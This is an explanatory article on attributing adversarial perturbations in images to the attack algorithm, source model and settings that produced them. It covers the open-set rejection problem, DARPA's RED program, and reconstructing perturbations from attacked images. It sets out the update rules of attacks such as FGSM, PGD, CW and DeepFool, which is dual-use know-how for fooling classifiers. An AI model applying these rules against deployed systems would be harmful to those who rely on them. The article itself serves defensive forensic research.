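# Recognizing unseen adversarial attacks in forensic attribution, and why imperceptible perturbations make it hard

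## Adversarial perturbations, attack attribution and the open-set problem

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The alteration is often tiny. In the best-known cases, a picture looks unchanged to a person, but an image classifier switches from the right label to a wrong one, sometimes with high confidence. Researchers demonstrated this effect on deep neural networks in 2013 and have since published many algorithms that compute such alterations.

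In forensic attribution, an analyst examines an attacked input, such as an image, to infer which algorithm altered it, which model the attacker used to compute the alteration, and with what settings. An attribution system learns to do this from examples of known attacks. New attacks keep appearing, so the system will eventually receive one that was absent from its training data, and it should then answer "none of these". The open-set problem is getting the system to give that answer for unseen attacks and only for them. The problem is harder than usual here because the only evidence is a change that the attacker deliberately kept small.

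### The perturbation and its size

The usual notation is x' = x + δ, where x is the clean input, δ the perturbation and x' the adversarial example. For an image, x is a list of pixel values and δ is a list of the same length, mostly small positive and negative numbers. An unattacked input is called benign.

Attack algorithms keep δ small by limiting or minimizing a norm, which is a single number for the size of the whole list. Four are in common use. Take an image of only four pixels and the perturbation δ = (3, 0, −4, 0):

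| Norm | What it measures | Value for δ |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many entries changed | 2 |
| L1 | the sum of the absolute changes | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| L2 | the square root of the sum of squared changes | √(9 + 16) = 5 |
| L-infinity | the largest single change | 4 |

L0 is not strictly a norm, but the literature calls it one. The choice of norm matters because each limit favours a different shape of perturbation. A tight L0 limit restricts the attacker to changing a few pixels, perhaps drastically, while a tight L-infinity limit allows small changes to every pixel. An analyst may therefore hope to infer the norm from an attacked image, and *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (2023) uses this as its example of inferring an attack strategy.

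### What "imperceptible" means in practice

An imperceptible perturbation is one that people do not notice, but most experiments measure its size with a mathematical norm instead of testing whether people see it. Dotter, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack Attribution*, an early study from the American research organization MITRE, treat the smallest perturbation as the most imperceptible and report no test with human viewers. This is normal practice and easier than testing people, but a norm can be a very poor measure of what people notice.

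In a 32-by-32 greyscale image with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), changing each of the 1,024 pixels up or down by 0.03 gives an L2 size of 0.03 × 32 = 0.96. Most people would miss this change in a textured photograph. Turning one pixel from black to white gives nearly the same L2 size, 1, but anyone can see the dot on a dark background. The L-infinity norm separates these two cases (0.03 against 1), but it can also be large when the image looks the same. If an image of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes shifts sideways by one pixel, every pixel changes by the full range, so L-infinity is 1 and L2 is 32, but the viewer sees the same stripes.

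Perceptual measures track human judgment of image similarity better than a pixel-by-pixel sum does. The structural similarity index compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) runs both images through a neural network and compares the internal activations, but neural networks are themselves vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

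The most direct check is to test the perturbation on people. Viewers see a clean and an altered version and say which is which. If they are right about half the time, the change is imperceptible under those conditions. The result depends heavily on the conditions, because a viewer who has ten seconds, a good screen and the original alongside will catch changes that someone glancing at a phone will miss. A perturbation can stay within a norm limit and still be noticeable, or exceed the limit and go unnoticed. A paper that calls its attacks imperceptible has usually shown only that they stay within a norm limit.

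A program that has the clean image can recover the perturbation δ by subtraction, even if δ is too faint for people to see. However, a forensic analyst normally doesn't have the clean image.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Detection determines only whether an input has been attacked, so even a good detector can be useless for every later step of the forensic analysis, including attribution.

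Attack attribution is the task of identifying what produced an attack. Dotter and colleagues split this into identifying the algorithm, the model and the settings, or hyperparameters. They assume that an earlier step has identified the input as adversarial, so their classifier doesn't have to handle benign inputs. Many attacks compute δ from the internals of a neural network, here called the source model, which may be the model under attack or a stand-in that the attacker trained or downloaded. *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* (2023) tries to infer the attributes of the attacked model from adversarial examples alone.

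Open-set rejection means deciding whether an attack lies outside the set of attacks the system learned. Dotter and colleagues gave their classifier no "unknown" class, which they say is inadequate in practice because nobody can train on every possible attack. They note that such a class would have to cover new models, norms and hyperparameters as well as new algorithms. A known algorithm with an unfamiliar setting is therefore an unknown attack if the system sorts attacks by both algorithm and setting, but not if it sorts them by algorithm alone.

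A perturbation alone rarely reveals who carried out an attack, because different groups can download the same attack library and a single group can use several. Dotter and colleagues treat the attack method as one clue among others, such as intent and infrastructure, that security analysts use to tie an intrusion to a threat group.

A recent theoretical result shows a limit on how much the perturbation reveals, even about an anonymous attacker. In *SHERLOC*, Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026) describe an attacker by what the attacker believes about the target model, can change and wants to achieve. They prove that, for linear models, an observed attack does not determine these three attributes, because for any choice of two, some choice of the third makes the attack optimal.

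A two-dimensional example shows why. One attacker wants the model's output as high as possible, believes the model weights its two inputs 2 to 1, and finds both equally easy to change. If the sum of squared changes is limited to 5, the best perturbation is (2, 1). Another attacker has the same goal but believes the weights are equal and finds the first input twice as easy to change. If the sum of squared changes is limited to 3, with the first square counted at half its value, this attacker's best perturbation is also (2, 1). The defender cannot tell from (2, 1) whether the attacker believes the first input has more weight or finds it easier to change.

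The experiments support this. In linear settings, the method of Choi and colleagues routinely found a hypothetical attacker who reproduced the observed attacks almost perfectly, but on two real datasets the recovered parameters were further from the true values than the starting guess. On synthetic data with a quadratic model, where the best attack varies from input to input, they recovered the attacker's capabilities and objective nearly exactly, though the attacker's knowledge was harder to recover. They also found that defending against a wrong but behaviourally equivalent attacker gave roughly 90 to 100% of the robustness gain from defending against the true one. These results have limited application to image forensics because the method assumes that the defender knows the clean inputs and the general form of the attacker. The proof also covers only linear models, so deep networks may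 leak more or less about the attacker.

Attack attribution is easily confused with open-set recognition of objects, a neighbouring field in which a classifier must handle kinds of object it wasn't trained on. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on dogs and cats that is then shown a fox. Some research adds an attacker, who perturbs the image of the fox until the classifier accepts it as a dog, or perturbs an image of a dog until the classifier rejects it. In attack attribution, the unknown is the attack, and the object hardly matters, since a photograph of an ordinary dog can carry a perturbation from an algorithm no analyst has seen. A method that does well on one problem may not help with the other.

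### Why anyone wants attribution

The clearest official statement of the motive is *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED)* (2020), a notice issued in July 2020 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research funder of the US military. It invited proposals for a program of the same name, covering falsified media as well as attacks on machine-learning models. DARPA asked for techniques that automatically recover the "toolchain" behind an attack, the tools and processes the attacker used, and argued that knowing these may help to identify the adversary. It also asked for scalable databases of toolchains, so that analysts could compare new attacks with old ones.

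Route Fifty's *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks* (2020) quotes more of DARPA's reasoning. If an attacker has slightly modified a public tool, that suggests they have the skill to modify existing tools. If the attack is of an unknown type, unrelated to anything earlier, the attacker may be highly skilled and well funded. This second inference is shaky because an attack is unknown relative to a particular database, and a database with gaps will return "unknown" even for a tool that an amateur downloaded. Dotter and colleagues also cite work on conventional cyber attacks by Clement Guitton and Elaine Korzak, who argue that sophistication does not necessarily point to a particular actor.

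DARPA's long-term goals were explicitly open-set. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, the agency wanted techniques that need little or no prior knowledge of specific toolchains, learn a signature from a few attacks, and group attacks automatically to reveal new families. Route Fifty describes a more modest first round, in which DARPA asked for approaches that generalize broadly and for roadmaps towards the other goals.

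The urgency of the need is disputed, including within the US defence establishment. Dotter and colleagues cite researchers' proof-of-concept attacks on Tesla's driver assistance, Amazon's Alexa and Microsoft's Azure. But a DARPA briefing (2025) for a later program on battlefield AI states that adversarial AI attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". RAND, the policy research institute, concludes in a report that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US military applications than academic work implies, because they require a lot of knowledge and cheaper methods often work better.

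Attribution may still matter for crisis management. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry published on 29 September, examines how such attacks could affect strategic stability. Its project summary, RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, reports that the difficulty of telling a malfunction from a deliberate attack, and of identifying who was responsible, creates room for miscalculation and mistrust. This is an argument about what could happen, based on five scenarios rather than past incidents.

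### What became of the program

RED was designed to be small. Its solicitation number places it under DARPA's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2019), a scheme for quick, high-risk studies. Projects were to have a feasibility phase of about three to nine months and a proof-of-concept phase of about nine to fifteen, and DARPA expected the two together to take no more than 18 months. It capped each award at $1 million and planned no follow-on acquisitions, though it could extend work on a promising prototype. Proposals for RED were due on 30 July 2020. If DARPA made awards as quickly as it intended, the work would have ended around spring 2022.

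There are few public records of the program after this point. DOT&E's *RED* (2022), a page from the Pentagon's operational testing office dated 9 May 2022, still describes the program in the present tense and names Bruce Draper as its lead. DARPA's *RED*, the undated program page, also uses the present tense. DARPA appears to have issued no closing statement or final report, and no public database of toolchains has surfaced. A restricted one may exist, since DARPA expected some awards under the parent scheme to require its permission before publication.

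RED's sister program, GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), aimed to defend models rather than trace attackers. DefenseScoop (2024) quotes Matt Turek, the DARPA official who was RED's first program manager, saying that some of GARD's tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. No comparable report exists for RED.

RED's visible legacy is a research literature. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022), which acknowledges RED funding, addresses how to recover δ from an attacked image. Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021) present two techniques for identifying and attributing attacks in *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*. The program's name remained in use after its original schedule ended, as the title of *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* by Yao, Guo and colleagues (2023),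 a monograph of about a hundred pages on attacks against both machines and people. The field lacks a shared catalogue that an analyst could use to classify an attack as known or unknown, and in practice each research group draws up its own list.

### Open-set recognition, formally

Let K be the set of attack classes in the training data (the known attacks), and let U be the set of all other attack classes (the unknown attacks). A closed-set classifier assigns every input to a class in K, so it always mislabels an attack from U. *Face-trace* (2026), a study that traces synthetic faces to the software that generated them, describes the same failure, in which a closed-set classifier may force images from an unseen generator into a known class.

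An open-set system adds a score and a threshold. For an input x it computes the most likely known class c(x), and a number s(x) that should be high when x resembles the known attacks and low when it does not. With a threshold τ, the rule is:

- if s(x) ≥ τ, output c(x);
- if s(x) < τ, output "unknown".

One simple score is the margin, the gap between the classifier's top probability and the runner-up. Suppose the system knows three attacks and the threshold τ is 0.3. An input with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 has a margin of 0.50, so the system names the first attack. An input with 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 has a margin of 0.05, so the system returns "unknown". Other scores measure how dense the training examples are around x, or how far x lies from them. *Proto-LeakNet* (2025), also about synthetic faces, uses density. It labels an unfamiliar source only as "unknown" and does not identify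 the new generator. An "unknown" result for an attack likewise indicates only that it is not one of the known attacks.

Scores of the first kind can mislead because the probabilities must add up to one across the known classes. A probability of 0.95 for attack A means that x looks much more like A than like B or C, even if it doesn't look much like A. An input from an unknown attack can be far from all the training data and still fall deep on A's side of the boundary.

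An ordinary classifier divides the space of all possible inputs among its known classes, including regions far from any training example. Those regions are called open space, and open space risk is the share of the space labelled "known" that lies in them. A classifier can reduce this risk by labelling inputs as known only when they are close to its training examples. But if its boundaries are too tight, it rejects known attacks that differ slightly from those examples, so designers have to balance these rejections against the risk of labelling unseen attacks as known.

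Shrinking the borders around known classes also doesn't help when an unknown attack falls inside a known cluster. In other open-set problems, this happens when the new class is closely related to a known one. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) reports that its method is worst at rejecting fine-tuned variants of known image generators. These variants inherit the family's fingerprint, so the classifier confidently attributes their images to a related generator it knows. Attack algorithms also come in families, so a new variant of a known attack could be misattributed in the same way.

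### Accuracy, AUROC and equal error rate

Accuracy is the fraction of inputs that a system labels correctly. It should be compared with the accuracy of guessing, which is one divided by the number of classes when the classes are equally large. Overall accuracy can also hide large differences between classes. Dotter and colleagues trained a classifier to tell three attack algorithms apart on small colour photographs and reached 70%, against 33% for guessing. The classifier was right on 97% of the images from the fast gradient sign method but only 48% of those from DeepFool. They count attribution as successful when it beats chance by a statistically significant margin. This is a reasonable test of whether a trace exists, but it falls far short of the evidence needed for an accusation.

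Rejecting unknown attacks depends on how well s(x) separates them from known ones. Suppose five inputs from known attacks score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and five from unknown attacks score 0.65, 0.3, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen known input scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, so computing it doesn't require choosing a threshold. Here the known input scores higher in 23 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would give 1.

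The equal error rate (EER) does depend on a threshold, τ. A false alarm is a known attack that the system rejects, and a miss is an unknown attack that it accepts. Raising τ produces more false alarms and fewer misses. At τ = 0.5, the system wrongly rejects one known input in five (the one scoring 0.4) and wrongly accepts one unknown input in five (the one scoring 0.65). The two rates are equal, so the EER is 20%. A lower EER is better, and 50% is chance. The EER also applies to detection, where a false alarm is a benign input flagged as attacked and a miss is an attack that goes unflagged.

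Neither number measures whether the classifier names the known attacks correctly. Suppose it mislabels the known input that scored 0.7 and names the other four correctly, for a closed-set accuracy of 80%. At τ = 0.5 it correctly names three known inputs and correctly rejects four unknown inputs, so it is right on 70% of all ten inputs, while the AUROC is still 0.92. Some papers therefore report a combined measure, the open-set classification rate, which credits a known input only if the system accepts it and names it correctly.

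An EER is calculated at a threshold chosen using the unknown attacks, but an analyst has to set τ before seeing them, so performance in use can be worse than the EER suggests. An average over many unknown classes can also hide one that the system almost never catches. *Known By Their Actions* (2026), which identifies AI browser agents from their clicks and timing, avoids this by reporting a separate AUROC for each agent it left out of training.

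## How attack algorithms leave distinguishable traces

An analyst can hope to tell attacks apart because each algorithm computes δ in a fixed way, and algorithms differ in which pixels they change and by how much. Most use the gradient of the loss. The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and its gradient lists, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. An attacker adjusts the pixels to raise the loss, without changing the network's weights, which engineers adjust during training to lower it.

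### One step: FGSM

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here ∇L is the gradient, and "sign" replaces each positive entry with +1 and each negative entry with −1. Every pixel therefore moves by the same amount ε, whether its gradient is large or tiny. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces a well-known demonstration in which a model classifies an image as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM step with ε = 0.007, the model classifies it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. An 8-bit image stores brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this ε is slightly less than two brightness levels.

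FGSM leaves a recognizable trace because it changes almost every pixel value by the same amount, ε. A histogram of the perturbation δ therefore has one spike at +ε, another at −ε and almost nothing between them. The main exceptions are nearly black or white pixels that could not change by the full ε without leaving the valid range.

Other attacks use the same gradient differently. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, write out the step for three norms. The L-infinity step keeps only the signs, as FGSM does. The L2 step keeps the gradient's proportions and rescales its length, and the L0 step changes only the pixel with the largest entry. Take an image of four pixels with the gradient (0.9, −0.1, 0.02, −0.5). With ε = 2/255, the FGSM step has an L2 length of 4/255. These are the three steps of that length, in units of 1/255:

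| Step | Exact change | After 8-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity (FGSM) | (2, −2, 2, −2) | (2, −2, 2, −2) |
| L2 | (3.5, −0.4, 0.1, −1.9) | (3, 0, 0, −2) |
| L0 | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |

The L2 step puts nearly all its energy into the two pixels with large gradients. Saving the image then rounds the changes to the other two to zero. An analyst who recovers (3, 0, 0, −2) is missing part of the gradient's pattern and might even suspect an attack that limits the number of pixels it changes. The FGSM step survives rounding because ε is a whole number of brightness levels.

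### Many steps: BIM and PGD

The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats smaller FGSM steps. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the update as a step followed by a correction:

x'ₙ₊₁ = Clip(x'ₙ + α · sign(∇L(x'ₙ)))

The step size is α, and "Clip" keeps every pixel within ε of its clean value. The attacker recomputes the gradient at every step. According to Sheatsley and colleagues, projected gradient descent (PGD) is the same algorithm except that it starts from a random point within the ε limit instead of from the clean image.

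Both attacks leave pixels saturated at the perturbation limit ε. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) sets ε to 8/255 and the step size α to 2/255 for both. With these settings, a pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the limit after four BIM steps and stays there, while a pixel whose gradient keeps changing sign stays between the two limits. In units of 1/255, a histogram of the perturbation δ has spikes at +8 and −8 and smaller ones at the even numbers between them.

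PGD's random start blurs the smaller spikes. A pixel that starts at +3.3 moves to 5.3, then 7.3, and then reaches the limit of 8. If its gradient then changes sign, it moves back to 6 and 4, the same values that BIM would produce. Reaching the limit removes the offset from the random start, so only pixels that never reached it help distinguish the two attacks.

### The smallest change that works: CW and DeepFool

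FGSM, BIM and PGD spend a fixed allowance. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the model, by minimizing

‖δ‖² + c · ℓ(x + δ)

The first term is the squared L2 size of the perturbation δ. The second, ℓ, stays positive until a wrong class outscores the right one by a margin the attacker can choose, then drops to zero. The constant c sets how much weight fooling the model gets relative to keeping δ small. Pixel changes don't collect at a maximum value, because the attack sets no fixed limit, and the optimizer shrinks any change that contributes little. The perturbation is therefore faint and uneven, and its size varies from image to image. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* reports an average L2 size of about 0.33.

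DeepFool has a similar aim but a more direct method. It treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the image, moves straight to it, and repeats if the real boundary turns out to be curved. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) describes this as finding the shortest distance across the decision boundary. If a wrong class trails the right one by a score of g, and w is the gradient of the wrong class's score minus the right one's, the step is

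δ = (g / ‖w‖²) · w

Let w be the same four numbers as before and g = 0.01. DeepFool's step is then about (2.1, −0.2, 0.05, −1.2)/255, which rounds to (2, 0, 0, −1)/255. The rounded change closes only 0.009 of the 0.01 gap, so the saved image no longer fools the model. DeepFool's overshoot setting stretches δ by a chosen percentage to carry the image past the boundary. In this example, stretches of 1% and 10% round to the same saved image, so nobody could tell from the file which was used.

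Both attacks produce minimal-norm perturbations concentrated where the gradient is large. *QShield* (2026) notes that DeepFool's perturbations are often orders of magnitude smaller than FGSM's.

### Blocks and patches

Square Attack uses trial and error instead of a gradient. The attacker submits altered images to the model and reads the scores. *QShield* describes the algorithm as applying random changes to small square regions and refining their position and strength over many attempts. This leaves a patchwork of straight-edged blocks whose arrangement depends heavily on chance.

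A patch attack confines the change to one region but lets the attacker do anything inside it. If m is a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 outside, the attacked image is

x' = (1 − m) · x + m · p

and the attacker optimizes the patch content p to raise the loss, often over many images and positions so that a printed sticker will work. Outside the patch, δ is exactly zero. This is the easiest trace to find, but patches are usually visible, so they fall mostly outside the imperceptible case.

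### Early closed-set evidence

These traces are patterns in the perturbation δ, but an analyst has only the perturbed image x', in which the photograph's content is much stronger than δ. Experiments are needed to show whether a classifier can still detect the traces.

Dotter and colleagues ran FGSM, DeepFool and CW on three source models (AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50) and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. They discarded any combination of attack, norm, settings and source model that did not effectively fool the model. Their accuracies varied widely:

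| What the classifier had to identify | Chance | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, L2 versions | 33% | 70–78% | 66–78% |
| Algorithm, L-infinity versions (CW stays L2) | 33% | 50–58% | 99–100% |
| Source model, for each attack | 33% | 50–83% | 84–100% |
| Norm, for FGSM | 50% | 70–90% | 99–100% |
| Norm, for DeepFool | 50% | 60% | 99% |

In the weakest of these results, the L-infinity comparison on VGG16 with CIFAR-10, the classifier recognized only 10% of the DeepFool images, a failure that the overall score obscures. The near-perfect MNIST scores are probably due in part to the digits' plain black background, which has no texture to conceal a small change to every pixel. Dotter and colleagues left the difference between the datasets for later work.

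The classifier identified an algorithm's settings less reliably. With three values to choose from, it was at chance for DeepFool on CIFAR-10 (28–36%) and for L-infinity FGSM on MNIST (32%). With the datasets swapped, it reached 67–70% for L-infinity FGSM on CIFAR-10 and 91–100% for L-infinity DeepFool on MNIST. Dotter and colleagues suggest that some algorithms produce much the same output across the range of settings. This is plausible for DeepFool, whose overshoot only scales δ, but it poorly explains the result for FGSM on MNIST, where ε ranged from 0.03 to 0.2, a difference that should be obvious on a black background. That classifier may have failed to train.

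It is also unclear whether the classifiers recognized a pattern or only how strong each attack was. Dotter and colleagues tried to check this by grouping images with perturbations of similar size, but the groups were too unbalanced to support a conclusion. This uncertainty matters because an attacker can change an attack's strength at will.

Goebel and colleagues borrowed two tools from image forensics to bring out the perturbation before classifying it. The Laplacian filter adds up a pixel's eight neighbours and subtracts eight times the pixel. The result is zero in flat areas and large where a pixel differs sharply from its neighbours, so the filter suppresses most of the photograph and keeps fine noise. The co-occurrence matrix is a 256-by-256 table that counts how often a pixel of brightness i sits next to one of brightness j. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually almost equal,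 so the counts cluster along the diagonal, and an attack spreads them away from it.

The training set contained 13 classes of ImageNet photographs: unattacked images, plus images attacked with FGSM and PGD at various settings on two source models. For sorting images into unattacked, FGSM and PGD, co-occurrence tables gave the highest average precision, 0.978, against 0.919 for a network given the raw pixels. Across all 13 classes, raw pixels gave the highest accuracy, 93%, against 84% for co-occurrence and 77% for the Laplacian. Co-occurrence likely did worse on this task because its tables discard where in the image each change occurred, and the source model mainly affects where the changes fall.

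The errors fit this explanation. With co-occurrence, the network assigned 75% of the weakest FGSM images from VGG16 to the matching FGSM class for ResNet50, getting the algorithm and strength right but the source model wrong. The raw-pixel network misclassified 24% of the same images as unattacked photographs.

Goebel and colleagues also estimated attack settings by interpolation. For example, if a network trained on step sizes 1 and 3 gives each a probability of one half, the estimate is 2. The step-size estimates were off by about 0.5 to 0.7, which is better than always answering 2. For the number of PGD steps, with true values of 8, 12 and 16, the typical error was 3.4 to 4.2. If the three values are equally common, that is worse than always answering 12, which gives an error of 3.3.

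### Reading the source model, and larger trials

*Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* tests how much information about the source model can be recovered from a perturbation. It covers 135 image classifiers that vary in architecture, filter size, activation function and the share of weights set to zero. One experiment fixed the architecture and left three properties to predict, each with three possible values, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time. Given the true perturbation δ, a small network averaged 97% accuracy for FGSM, 95% for L-infinity PGD and 97% for CW. It reached 83–85% for two attacks that estimate the gradient by querying the model, but only 44% for Square. This order makes sense because a perturbation that depends less on the gradient carries less information about the model.

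With the adversarial example x' as input instead of the perturbation δ, accuracy dropped to 79% for FGSM and to 35% for CW, which is barely above chance. Estimating δ from x' first recovered part of the lost accuracy.

In *Scalable Attribution of Adversarial Attacks via Multi-Task Learning*, Guo, Han and colleagues (2023) ran a larger trial on ImageNet, using FGSM, PGD and CW on five source models at 20 settings each. A classifier with a separate class for every combination needs 300 classes (3 × 5 × 20). Their classifier was right on 94% of the FGSM images, 63% of the PGD images and 26% of the CW images. This ranking follows from the attacks' update rules. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the limit ε, whereas PGD changes only some pixels by that much. The CW setting was the margin by which the wrong class must win, which does not correspond to a fixed change in brightness.

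Guo and colleagues built a single network with separate outputs for the attack algorithm, the source model and a numerical estimate of the setting, which avoids needing a class for every combination. The network uses its prediction of the algorithm to estimate the setting. It identified the algorithm correctly for 99.78% of images and the source model for 97.84%. Separate networks of the same type reached 98.68% and 94.72%, so the shared design improved accuracy by only 1.10 and 3.12 percentage points.

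These are the best closed-set figures for images among the early studies, but they come from easy conditions. The weakest FGSM and PGD attacks had ε = 10/255, above the 8/255 used in many experiments, and the strongest had 200/255, almost four-fifths of the brightness range. A strong FGSM perturbation is easy to tell from a weak CW one. When Guo and colleagues rebuilt the network of Dotter and colleagues and trained it on their own data, it identified the algorithm in 88.5% of cases, well above the original scores on CIFAR-10. The comparison is rough because the two sets of attacks differ, but it suggests that part of the progress since 2021 came from the data.

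### Closed-set results since 2025

New closed-set results for images appear to be scarce, but recent work covers other kinds of data. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) classified eight attacks on systems that detect intrusions from summaries of network traffic. Accuracy was 97%, against 12.5% for guessing. FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and the query-based ZOO were almost perfectly separable. The two versions of CW, the query-based HopSkipJump and the L0 attack JSMA were slightly harder to identify, with F1 scores (which account for both missed cases and false labels) of 0.93 to 0.95.

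The result confirms that attack traces also occur outside images, but it offers little evidence about faint changes in photographs. Alatawi altered the numerical features directly rather than real traffic, and warns against treating the score as evidence about unseen attacks.

*ReLATE+* (2025), a system for time-series data, sorts attacks into only two groups. One contains FGSM, BIM and similar gradient attacks, and the other contains DeepFool and other attacks that optimize or probe the decision boundary. The system does this to choose a model that will withstand the attack, and the exact algorithm may not matter for that choice.

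### Why related attacks look alike

Different algorithms can produce the same perturbation. If the signs of the gradient never change during a PGD attack, and there are enough steps, every pixel is changed by plus or minus ε, which is also the result of a single FGSM step of size ε. PGD can be distinguished from FGSM only to the extent that the gradient's signs change during the attack.

CW and DeepFool resemble each other because they solve nearly the same problem. In the L2 comparison on CIFAR-10, Dotter and colleagues' classifier recognized at least 97% of the FGSM images from every source model, but its accuracy on CW and DeepFool ranged from 30% to 83%. This would be expected if it mostly confused the two with each other. However, Alatawi could separate DeepFool from both versions of CW in network data.

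An attack's norm can shape its trace more than the algorithm it is named for. In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, a network trained to predict model properties from one attack could often predict them from other attacks with the same norm. L-infinity PGD grouped with FGSM, while L2 PGD grouped with CW. An analyst who puts both kinds of PGD in one class is therefore combining two different traces.

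Closely related source models are also easy to confuse. Guo and colleagues found that attacks computed on VGG16 and VGG19, two versions of one design, overlapped slightly. The model-parsing study links this confusion to transfer, the tendency of an attack computed on one model to fool another. Attacks transfer well between models with similar gradients, and similar gradients produce similar perturbations. An attack that works against many models is therefore hard to trace to any one of them.

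### What counts as a new attack

Attack classes are partly a convention. Sheatsley and colleagues found that well-known attack algorithms are made of interchangeable parts: four loss functions, three ways of weighting the gradient, three norms, four optimizers, an optional random start, and an optional change of variables that keeps pixels within the valid range. Combining them gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, of which 568 were previously unexplored. *The Attack Generator* (2019) had already urged researchers to concentrate on new building blocks instead of publishing fully assembled attacks.

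Researchers define attack classes inconsistently. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* counts BIM and PGD as two attacks, while *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* describes them under one heading. Alatawi puts the L2 and L-infinity versions of CW in separate classes. AutoAttack usually counts as one attack, although it combines four, including Square. An image labelled "AutoAttack" carries the trace of whichever of the four succeeded on it.

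If every setting has its own class, as in the 300-class scheme of Guo and colleagues, PGD with a new step size is a new attack. Goebel and colleagues instead treat it as a known attack with a setting between known values, and *ReLATE+* would group it with FGSM. How finely to divide attacks depends on the purpose. A defender choosing a more robust model may need only the group, whereas an investigator comparing two incidents would want the exact settings, because an unusual value found in both could connect them. But separate classes are not useful if their images cannot be distinguished, as with the two overshoot settings that round to the same image.

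How attacks are divided into classes also determines what counts as an error in an open-set test. Suppose a system has learned BIM and receives an image attacked with PGD. If the two are separate classes, the correct answer is "unknown", but the only evidence for it is the trace of PGD's random start, which disappears wherever a pixel reaches the perturbation limit. The answer "BIM" would be scored as wrong, even though it describes the algorithm almost completely. If the test holds out Square instead, the system has to reject a perturbation made of blocks, which looks nothing like BIM's. Scores from the two tests are not comparable, even though both measure performance on an unseen attack.

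## Recovering the perturbation from the attacked input

The photograph hides much of the perturbation from a classifier that sees only the attacked image. In *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, Nicholson and Emanuele (2023) trained the same type of neural network twice to sort attacks into 17 classes. The network given the true perturbations was right 99.4% of the time, compared with 54.84% for the one given the attacked images.

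An attribution system should therefore try to estimate the perturbation first. The usual way is to reconstruct the image as it was before the attack and subtract the reconstruction from the attacked image.

### The residual

Call the reconstruction x̂. The residual is

r = x' − x̂

Since x' = x + δ, this is the same as

r = δ + (x − x̂)

The residual is the perturbation δ plus the reconstruction error, x − x̂. If the reconstruction is perfect, the residual is exactly δ. Otherwise the residual also contains the full reconstruction error, and the analyst cannot tell which part came from the attacker.

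Take four neighbouring pixels that cross an edge in a photograph, measured in brightness levels:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image x | 100 | 104 | 180 | 183 |
| Perturbation δ | +2 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Attacked image x' | 102 | 106 | 178 | 185 |
| Reconstruction x̂ | 101 | 112 | 171 | 184 |
| Residual x' − x̂ | +1 | −6 | +7 | +1 |

The reconstruction has slightly blurred the edge, so the two largest entries in the residual come from the photograph, and both have the opposite sign to the perturbation.

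A reconstruction can also fail by changing too little. If x̂ is identical to x', the reconstruction still contains the perturbation and the residual is zero everywhere. A good reconstructor has to remove the perturbation but keep the photograph's fine detail, even though the two can look very similar.

The error in the recovered perturbation is often comparable to the perturbation itself and can exceed it. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* tested its own denoiser, a network trained to remove perturbations, on a set of PGD images. The perturbations had an average L2 size of 20.60, and the denoiser's average error was 11.73, more than half of that. In a test on CIFAR-10, the attack could change each colour value by at most 8/255. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, this limits the perturbation's L2 size to √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. A second denoiser,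 borrowed from a defence method, had an average error of 4.50, more than two and a half times that maximum. Both denoisers were trained on larger ImageNet photographs, which made this test harder.

The same subtraction works for sound. AdvEst, a system for attacks on speaker identification, uses a speech denoiser for the reconstruction.

### JPEG and compressed sensing

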